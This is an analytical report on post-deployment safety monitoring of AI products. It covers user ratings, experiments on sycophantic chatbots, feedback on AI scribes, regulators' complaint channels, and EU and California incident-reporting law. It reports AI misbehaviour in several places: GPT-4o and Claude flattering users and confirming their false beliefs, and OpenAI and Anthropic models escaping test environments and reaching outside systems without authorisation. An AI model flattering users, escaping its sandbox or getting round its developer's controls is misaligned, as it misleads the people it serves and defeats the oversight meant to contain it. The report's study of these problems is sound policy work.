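Lower scores also don't show whether OpenAI has kept its promise about release decisions. The clearest evidence would be an update that OpenAI held back even though users liked it, and the company has had commercial reasons not to do this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October 2025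 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Usage has the same weakness as ratings when a company treats it as a sign of quality. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but in either case heavy use would not be a sign of benefit.

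### Experiments with flattering chatbots

The GPT-4o case shows that a harmful update can pass a user trial. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people that tested whether the same answers can both worsen people's judgement and earn higher ratings.

The first two experiments used scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose four cases in which the forum had blamed the person asking but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined themselves as that person and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends and how good the reply was.

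In the third experiment, 800 people were randomly assigned to a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o and discussed a real conflict from their own lives with it over eight rounds. The table shows how the flattered group's average answers differed from the other group's.

| | Scenarios, first experiment (804 people) | Scenarios, second experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
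| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | about 15% higher | 9% higher |

People who had read flattery were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person (50%, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism). In the live chats, people trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

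In the second experiment, AI wrote all of the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People rated the replies lower when they were told AI wrote them, but the flattery changed their judgement just as much. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. Ratings can therefore fail to reveal a problem even when users believe they are judging the advice critically.

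The study compared flattery with criticism and included no neutral reply. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the critical chatbot in the live chats had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some of the people it criticised may have been in the right, so the live experiment can't show that flattery made judgements less accurate in each case. The scenarios provide better evidence on accuracy, because there the researchers could compare judgements with the forum's verdict. Dislike of a harsh critic may also explain part of the difference in ratings.

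All participants lived in the United States, and apart from the messages they wrote, the experiments measured their intentions rather than their behaviour. Even so, the results show a weakness in using ratings as evidence of safety. In all three experiments, a company choosing the higher-rated kind of reply would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise.

### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

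Evidence from ordinary use comes from a study of Anthropic's chatbot by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that don't fit the person's own values. A transcript seldom shows whether this has happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it, in three forms:

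- Reality distortion, for example when Claude confirms a user's belief that colleagues are spying on him.
- Value judgement distortion, for example when a user lets Claude decide whether her partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, for example when a user sends a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

The researchers took about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form. Anthropic reports severe reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgement distortion in about 1 in 2,100 and severe action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe cases of any form made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

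These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a case the human rated "severe" counts as a match even if the model rated it "moderate". The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across all subjects, so it is not just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

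The researchers then looked at conversations containing signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted someone else's. Some of these users had sent a message Claude wrote, then returned to say it "wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it. Most of these people still held the belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

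The study compared different conversations and did not ask the same people to rate a conversation twice, so it does not show that people change their minds once they have acted on bad advice. The researchers also identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, so the low ratings in that group are partly a result of how they selected it. People who regretted an action and never told Claude are missing from the group. The finding about false beliefs is more informative, because it concerns people who appear to have been harmed and were still satisfied.

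Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude generate 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then used the preference model to pick the best answer from groups of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers among those picked barely changed as the groups grew, though it should have risen if the preference model rewarded disempowerment. Including honesty and harmlessness in the training may have removed some of the bias in users' raw ratings, but it did not produce a model that reliably rejected disempowering answers.

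Ratings are also hard to use for tracking safety over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during the year, and the researchers could not say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As Claude improved, users may also have clicked thumbs-down on fewer simple mistakes, which would raise the share of troubling conversations even if the number of troubling ones stayed the same.

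Measuring well-being directly avoids this difficulty. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use from 2025, neither of which found lasting benefits to psychological or social health. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people tended to follow the AI's advice but felt no better in the long run, so whether people follow advice, like how highly they rate it, is a poor substitute for measuring how it affects them.

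### Harms that users notice at once

Flattery may be a special case, because users know when code fails to run, when a chatbot refuses a harmless request or when an answer ignores the question. Even in its post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Ratings are a fast and cheap way to detect faults like these, and a sudden rise in thumbs-down clicks after an update is a good reason to investigate.

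A thumbs-down doesn't identify what was wrong with a response. Someone who asks for help with a crime may click thumbs-down because the chatbot rightly refused. If a company trains on such ratings without reading the conversations, it may weaken refusals that protect people. Users also miss errors that they don't know enough to recognise.

| Problem | Likely rating | What an assessor also needs |
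|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | Thumbs-down | The error message and the product's version |
| Refusal, whether justified or not | Thumbs-down | A reviewer's judgement of the request |
| Plausible but wrong medical advice | Thumbs-up | A clinician's check of the answer |
| Unjustified support for the user in a quarrel | Thumbs-up | The other person's account, or an impartial reader |
| Dependence that grows over months | Mostly thumbs-up | Follow-up of the same users over time |

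Average ratings can also hide rare harms that users do notice. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's ratings are thumbs-up, and an update doubles the rate of a severe harm from 1 in 1,300 conversations to 2 in 1,300. Even if every additional victim clicks thumbs-down, the approval rate falls by only about 0.06 percentage points. In an A/B test with 100,000 ratings in each group, chance would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 0.18 points. The test would probably miss the increase in harm, but a person reading the thumbs-down conversations might find it quickly.

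Asking users to rate the advice again weeks later, in line with OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction, would catch some harms that take time to appear. A user who regrets sending a message could say so. But a user who still believes that his colleagues are spying on him would probably give the same high rating, and the colleagues could not rate the conversation.

Ratings are most useful for choosing which conversations to examine. In subjects such as health and relationships, reviewers should read a random sample of the thumbs-up conversations as well as the thumbs-down ones, since many of the distorted beliefs Sharma and colleagues found were in conversations users had liked.

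## What users' written reports reveal

A written comment, unlike a thumbs-down, can explain what was wrong, but few people write one. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses comments that doctors in a large US hospital system wrote about Abridge, an optional AI scribe, in a comment box inside the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used Abridge in 50,123 patient encounters. They commented on 467 of these encounters, or 0.93%. All the comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151, nearly a third of the total.

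### Doctors' comments on AI scribes

The researchers wanted to find safety problems without deciding in advance what to look for. Software converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped comments with similar numbers. On the first attempt, some groups contained only material irrelevant to safety, such as praise or fragments like "Hi". The software also left 148 comments ungrouped, some of which described clear safety problems. The researchers removed 77 irrelevant comments and ran the software again on the other 390, which produced clearer groups.

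| Group | Comments | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 | Misspelt drug names, wrong doses, vague instructions for changing a dose gradually |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | Missing symptoms, missing phone number for the sleep centre |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | Misspelt names, wrong pronouns |
| Records of discussions | 59 | Missing risks and benefits of surgery |
| Misattribution | 37 | A carer's history recorded as the patient's |
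| Layout | 34 | Examination findings in the wrong section |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | Missing or disorganised information |
| History and plan | 28 | Missing diagnoses, plans for problems that nobody had discussed |

Even after the filtering, about a quarter of the comments were about wording and layout. The medication comments are more worrying, and specific enough to act on. For example, the hospital could tell doctors to check every schedule that raises or lowers a dose.

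The sleep-medicine group appears to reflect one specialist who commented often, so its size is poor evidence that Abridge handles sleep medicine worse than other fields. Dai, Huang and colleagues tried to limit such effects by keeping at most 10 comments from each physician. The sleep group shrank to 13 comments but did not disappear, perhaps partly because they kept the comments closest in meaning to each physician's average, which favours whatever that physician complains about most. The specialist may still be right, so a sleep clinic should check its notes for missing symptoms even if only one doctor has reported the problem.

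The 72 medication comments amount to 0.14% of the 50,123 encounters, but this would be Abridge's error rate only if doctors reported every error. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never wrote a comment, and as Dai, Huang and colleagues point out, a doctor may correct a mistake without reporting it. Errors that no doctor noticed, which are the most likely to hurt patients, produce no comments. If doctors reported one medication error in 100, errors would affect about 14% of encounters, but if they reported half, the figure would be about 0.3%. The comments alone can't show which is closer. Many encounters may also have involved no discussion of medicines, so this kind of error could not have occurred in them.

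The hospital system also surveyed all users of AI scribes, and the researchers analysed 428 written answers from 279 physicians. Only 50 of them used Abridge, and the rest used other companies' products. The physicians described similar problems, including incorrect vaccination records, invented diagnoses and confusion about who was speaking when several people were present. They also mentioned benefits that a complaints channel would rarely record, such as fewer typing mistakes and more time to concentrate on the patient. The survey makes it less likely that the problems were limited to 55 people or one product, but it doesn't provide an error rate either. To measure one, the hospital would need to compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the consultations.

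### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

No hospital collects comments from most chatbot users, but many of them post about chatbots online. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The posts came from 89,346 people, most of whom posted only once, so no single user could distort the results as the sleep specialist did.

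The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network that can find recurring themes in text without being given a list of them. It produced 128 themes, and the researchers discarded 42 that were too general, too rare or outside their focus. Another AI model then marked which of the remaining 86 themes appeared in each post. The researchers tracked each theme's share of daily posts and looked for changes in its trend around 12 major model releases. They repeated this on 100 random resamples of the posts and reported a change only if it appeared in at least half of them.

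Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. More than 2,000 people wrote about each theme, but only 446 wrote about both.

The timing does not prove that GPT-4o caused the rise. The method could place a turning point only on one of the 12 release dates, and OpenAI made other changes around the same time, such as adding a memory feature in April 2024. Dai, Garcia and colleagues make no formal causal claim.

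The rise in posts about therapy also does not show how many people used ChatGPT for emotional support. People post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, perhaps because programming with ChatGPT seemed too ordinary to mention, or because programmers had moved to specialist forums. Similarly, posts about therapy could have become more common because people felt more comfortable admitting that they used ChatGPT for it. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

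OpenAI has the usage data that the researchers lacked. In September 2025 its economics team reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues, a share it called fairly small. But a rare use can still matter a great deal to the people involved. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, 1,332 posts on the forum complained about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 30% of these complaints involved emotional support or attachment.

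The posts are also weak evidence of harm. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Some of these writers may have been worse off than they realised, but a post about therapy shows a use that needs study and doesn't establish that anyone was harmed.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues also tested whether analysts could have spotted the rise as it happened. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, compares new posts with a theme's past level and raises an alert when the theme has grown by more than chance would explain. Repeated daily checks will usually produce a false alarm eventually, so they used a test designed to limit the overall chance of one to 10%. When run on the old posts, PuLSE first raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the flattering GPT-4o update.

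The therapy alert was easier to get because the researchers chose that theme by hand, already knowing that it mattered. When they instead used themes that the software had learned from posts up to March 2023, they got no alert, probably because those themes captured therapy too poorly. A theme about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time as the therapy theme, but an analyst in 2024 might not have seen it as a safety concern.

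OpenAI also knew about the hazard before the alert date. The safety document it published for GPT-4o in August 2024 discussed emotional reliance. An alert in October would have added evidence that this kind of use was growing, and OpenAI could then have checked its logs.

### Collections organised by outsiders

Outsiders can sometimes measure usage without the company's help. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, the browser extension for reporting YouTube videos that people regretted watching, also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, so Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) could give rates of reported regrets as well as counts. In *FairFare* (2025), Calacci, Rao and colleagues describe a tool they built with a Colorado union to study the algorithms that set ride-hailing drivers' pay. Drivers linked their Uber accounts to the tool, which compared what passengers had paid with what Uber had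 kept.

| | RegretsReporter | FairFare |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37,380 people installed it and 1,662 sent reports | 45 drivers |
| Data | 3,362 reports, July 2020 to May 2021 | 76,625 rides, January 2017 to November 2024 |
| Main finding | 13.9 regrets per 10,000 recommended videos, against 9.6 per 10,000 videos found by searching | Uber kept 30% of the fare on average |
| What followed | YouTube commented publicly but disclosed no change to its algorithm | Colorado passed a law on pay transparency in June 2024 |

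Mozilla also reported that 71% of regretted videos came from YouTube's recommendations. The journalist Casey Newton objected that recommendations account for most viewing and so should account for most regrets (Tubefilter, 2021). YouTube has put their share of viewing time at about 70%, so the 71% figure alone doesn't show that people regret recommended videos more often than others. Volunteers did, however, report recommended videos at a rate over 40% higher than videos they had searched for. This comparison is better evidence because it accounts for how many videos they watched from each source.

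These rates still depend on people's willingness to report. A volunteer may be quicker to report a video they never asked for than one they searched for. Mozilla found 17.5 regrets per 10,000 videos in countries where English is not the main language and 11.0 where it is, but acknowledges that cultural differences in reporting may explain some of the gap. Mozilla also stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report, assuming that the person no longer used the extension. This makes the rates higher than if it had counted every video.

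A video that someone regrets watching is not necessarily harmful, and Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Research assistants checked about a third of the reports against YouTube's rules. From their judgements, Mozilla estimated that 12.2% of the reported videos did not belong on YouTube or in its recommendations. Mozilla later used data from 22,722 people to study how much control YouTube's settings give users over its recommendations.

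Before seeing their FairFare data, drivers estimated that Uber kept 55% of their fares. The actual figure in that comparison was 33%, still well above the 21% they considered fair. A written complaint that Uber took more than half would have been sincere and based on a real grievance, but the number would have been badly wrong. Account records avoid this problem, although the 45 drivers were recruited by a union and may not be typical.

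The drivers also improved the study's design. The researchers first planned to have passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers warned that a passenger's complaint could lead Uber to close their accounts, so the team retrieved the records through a payroll service instead.

Colorado's law requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers and passengers how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received. FairFare's influence on the law is hard to establish. In Princeton CITP's *Building on Colorado's Success*, members of the research team say that they influenced the negotiations and the wording of the bill. But Calacci and colleagues write in their paper that they could not trace any phrase in the law to their data. Their evidence of influence comes from an interview with two union organisers who planned to keep working with them.

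The organisers found extreme cases, such as rides where Uber had kept 80% or more, especially useful in negotiations. When the averages did not support their arguments, they looked for data that did. Even good evidence may not be enough to change a company's behaviour. According to OnLabor's *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements*, the companies have fiercely opposed laws that would make them disclose their take rates, and most attempts to pass one have failed.

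### Complaints to public bodies

Very few people complain to the government about a chatbot. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* is based on records from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, which received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide at the time. Even if only a tenth of them were American, that would be about one complaint for every 750,000 American users. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, in a database meant to guide law enforcement.

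Some of the 93 complaints were about difficulty cancelling a subscription, and others described mental illness. An assessor can therefore learn little from the total until someone has read and sorted the complaints.

Individual complaints can be more useful than a count of them. One complaint reproduced in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) accuses OpenAI of keeping users' data indefinitely while claiming to delete it. Another says that shared links exposed private conversations to the public, and mentions an option that OpenAI added in late July 2025. Both claims are specific enough for an investigator to check against the company's records, though the complaints don't prove them.

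The FTC can demand such records. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links the agency's recent demands to growing public concern about the most capable models, but this does not show that consumers' complaints prompted them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles complaints case by case, which can help individual customers without fixing the cause of their problem. Suppose a bank's AI assistant gives 1,000 customers the same wrong answer about overdraft fees. The bank could refund everyone who complains and never correct the assistant. Dai and colleagues, in their paper on aggregated individual reporting, write that they know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from studying the bureau's complaints as a whole. But academics have found troubling trends by analysing the complaints together, so the problem is how the bureau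 uses its data.

AI tools may also be changing how many people complain. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) says that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026 because ordinary people were using AI to file them. If this explanation is right, financial companies may be treating their customers no worse than before. The complaint count alone can't show whether treatment has worsened, but the error rate in a random sample of accounts could help.

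### Databases built from news

Public databases of AI incidents get their entries in different ways. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, typically about events in the news. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI-related headlines from around the world. The MIT AI Risk Repository adds its own categories to entries from the AI Incident Database, so combining their totals would count the same events twice.

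An event usually enters these databases only if a journalist hears about it and an editor considers it worth publishing. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns police in New Orleans who used facial recognition software despite a ban. Dai and colleagues point out that the harm came from the police's decision to use the software, not from a particular failure of it. But when a doctor corrects a wrong dose in an AI scribe's note, the error will almost never become news, however common such errors are.

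News coverage can also rise at a different time from the problem. The earliest news report of ChatGPT-induced psychosis that Dai, Garcia and colleagues know of appeared in *Rolling Stone* in May 2025, and stories about chatbots' psychological effects then became much more common. By then, Reddit posts about emotional support had been increasing for a year. These posts are not directly comparable to the articles, which described illness rather than a kind of use. But someone who counted only news stories would have seen a sudden increase in mid-2025, partly because journalists had started looking for cases.

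A growing total in a news-based database could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or greater interest from editors. An analyst can't separate these explanations, because the databases cover every kind of AI system and don't record how many people are exposed to each one. Dai and colleagues conclude that the entries allow little more than a rough count of news events by type and severity.

The databases are still useful for finding hazards. A journalist may have interviewed the people involved and read the documents, which nobody has done for a typical anonymous complaint. The maker of a new product can search the entries for similar products and test whether its product could fail the same way.

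### Audits led by users

Users sometimes investigate a product together. One user posts a strange result, others try to reproduce it, and their replies show whether the problem affects more than one account. Shen and colleagues (2021), whose work Dai and colleagues discuss, call this "everyday algorithm auditing". They found that people draw on their cultural background and their knowledge of how they use a product, which a company's testers may not share.

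Researchers have also organised such audits. Dai and colleagues cite studies in which users' findings clustered around shared problems, some previously unknown. The users also disagreed about what was harmful. An assessor should record who objects to an output and why, because an average score could hide a problem that affects only one group.

Participants in a study by DeVos and colleagues (2022) were unsure whether some behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they did not know how other people had experienced the system. Showing users each other's reports could help them recognise a shared problem. It could also lead them to report whatever is already getting attention, so an organiser could ask each person for their own account before showing them anyone else's.

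User-led audits can't measure how often a product fails in ordinary use, because participants choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. If 30 of 100 such prompts produce a harmful answer, the rate in everyday conversations could be far lower. The audits may still expose a serious fault that ordinary users would take months to encounter.

Most studies of these audits were small, and the research has its own selection bias. Shen and colleagues analysed cases that had already become prominent on social media, so audits that found a real fault but attracted no attention are likely to be missing. Organisers have also struggled to combine many users' findings and to get companies to act on them.

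### Coordinated and false reports

If reports can lead a company to change or withdraw a product, some people will have a reason to send false ones. Dai and colleagues point to review bombing, in which a crowd floods a website with hostile reviews, and to experiments suggesting that participants in crowdsourced projects can be adversarial.

False reports do the most damage where genuine ones are scarce. Fifty invented complaints would have raised the FTC's yearly total for ChatGPT by more than half. Even a busy forum can be vulnerable on a particular theme. The Reddit study covered about 125 posts a day, so a theme in 3% of them appears in roughly 110 posts a month, and fifty fake posts would increase that number by over 40%.

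Suspicious patterns often have innocent explanations. OpenAI withdrew a model that many people liked when it released GPT-5, and over the next week the forum received about 700 posts a day, many with similar complaints. An analyst looking only at the volume might have suspected a campaign. Ignoring first-time posters would not be a workable way to screen out campaigns, because they write about half of the forum's daily posts.

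Mozilla excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, when the next highest number was 65, because it feared they would make the results less representative. It did not accuse them of dishonesty. Excluding such people is reasonable when calculating a rate. When looking for hazards, however, someone should still read their reports, because a person who sends hundreds may be malicious or may be paying closer attention than everyone else.

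Coordinated reports can still be genuine. A union recruited the drivers for FairFare partly to influence legislation, but the data came from their Uber accounts. The researchers also took several rides and confirmed that the records matched what the driver and passenger had seen.

User reports about chatbots would be harder to fake if they included a session identifier that the company could match to its logs. But the company holds those logs and may have an interest in dismissing complaints as a campaign. A regulator could resolve a dispute over whether the reports are real by choosing a random sample of them and requiring the company to produce the matching conversations.

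## Reports from developers, researchers and regulators

Users report faults in AI products voluntarily, but laws in the European Union and California now require some companies to report their most serious incidents to a public authority. A company can supply details that no user has, including the exact version of the model and the cause of the failure. However, each law covers only certain companies and harms, and some of the requirements have not yet taken effect.

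### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans. Article 72 requires a system's provider, usually the company that sells it under its own name, to plan and carry out post-market monitoring, which begins after the system is released. The provider must collect and analyze data from deployers and other sources on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

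Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
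- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. According to Bluenote Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, it must do so no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. A provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later. The authority has 7 days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*.

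The word "indirectly" covers harm that happens when a person acts on a system's output. Suppose hiring software gives women lower scores and a recruiter relies on the scores. The recruiter makes the decisions, but the software may have led indirectly to unlawful discrimination. The rejected applicants probably don't know their scores, and the provider may not know whom the recruiter hired. The Act requires deployers to inform the provider and the authority when they identify a serious incident, so a report may depend on whether the recruiter checks for discrimination.

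The AI Act requires companies that already report incidents under equivalent EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of finance, where a company would report a discriminatory loan decision under the AI Act but a major computer failure to the financial regulators. Anyone counting AI incidents at banks would need both sets of reports.

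### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

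The Omnibus's list of postponed provisions omits Articles 72 and 73 but includes the rules that define which systems are high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty. The duty therefore seems to be in force without any systems to apply to yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) also gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems.

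Older products may be exempt from the duty for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore sell the same hiring software from 2026 onwards and never have to report an incident under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. In the first years of reporting, newer products may account for more reports than older ones simply because the law covers more of them.

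The Omnibus also dropped a planned compulsory template for post-market monitoring. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives companies more freedom to fit their monitoring plans to their products, but may leave regulators with data they cannot easily compare.

Providers of some products will send their reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. These are mainly products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and AI systems within very large online platforms. The change could help one office recognise the same fault in several countries, but it affects only high-risk systems, which do not automatically include general chatbots.

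The European Commission's guidance on what counts as a serious incident was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft for consultation that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It had not published a final version by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists some of the draft's examples of a malfunction, including misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. A provider must report a malfunction only if it leads to one of the four harms. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the Act's terms as vague. Until the guidance is final, two companies could in good faith reach different conclusions about the same event.

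### Rules for the most capable models

The EU has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55 requires their providers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. This duty, which the Omnibus did not postpone, has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

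The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The code's reporting commitment, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, sets a different deadline for each kind of harm.

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
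| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident that takes three months to resolve could produce five documents, which an analyst should count as one event.

Under the code, a report should give the chain of events, an analysis of the cause and any related patterns, including near misses. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes that the Commission's template, adopted in November 2025, has matching fields. The code also suggests that companies look for incidents in news stories, social media and research papers, and tell users how to report them. A user's complaint can therefore make a company aware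 of an incident and start the deadline.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of a test and enters someone else's systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running software. Some states have their own rules for developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones.

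| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | In force, but the rules defining high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | In force and enforceable |
| California's SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
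| New York's RAISE Act | State government | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State government | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

California's deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident". SB 53 defines four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury
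- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Fischer and Presta write that New York and Illinois define an incident in essentially the same way as California. So although reporting will become faster in 2027, companies in those states will have to report few incidents that California's law does not already cover.

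### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had left a test environment during an internal evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office, and later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation.

California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. A model had escaped its developer's control, but nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the state's definition. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold.

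*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are less certain, because the breach arguably caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's non-binding guidelines for general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting them. A company that has signed the Code would therefore find it hard to argue that a serious breach need not be reported.

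There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers a model still being tested. The Act exempts research, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the exemption extends. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who argue that the incident could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code of Practice supports this view, since its reporting commitments cover a model's whole life, including the period before release.

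Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as the first test of how the EU will enforce its AI rules.

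OpenAI handled a later incident, known as "RubyGems", differently. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. The law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company must report it. A count of formal reports would have missed this incident, even though the regulator already knew about it.

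### Channels for everyone else

The EU and California also let people outside the company raise a concern with a public authority.

| Channel | Who can use it | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act | Take it into account when deciding what to check |
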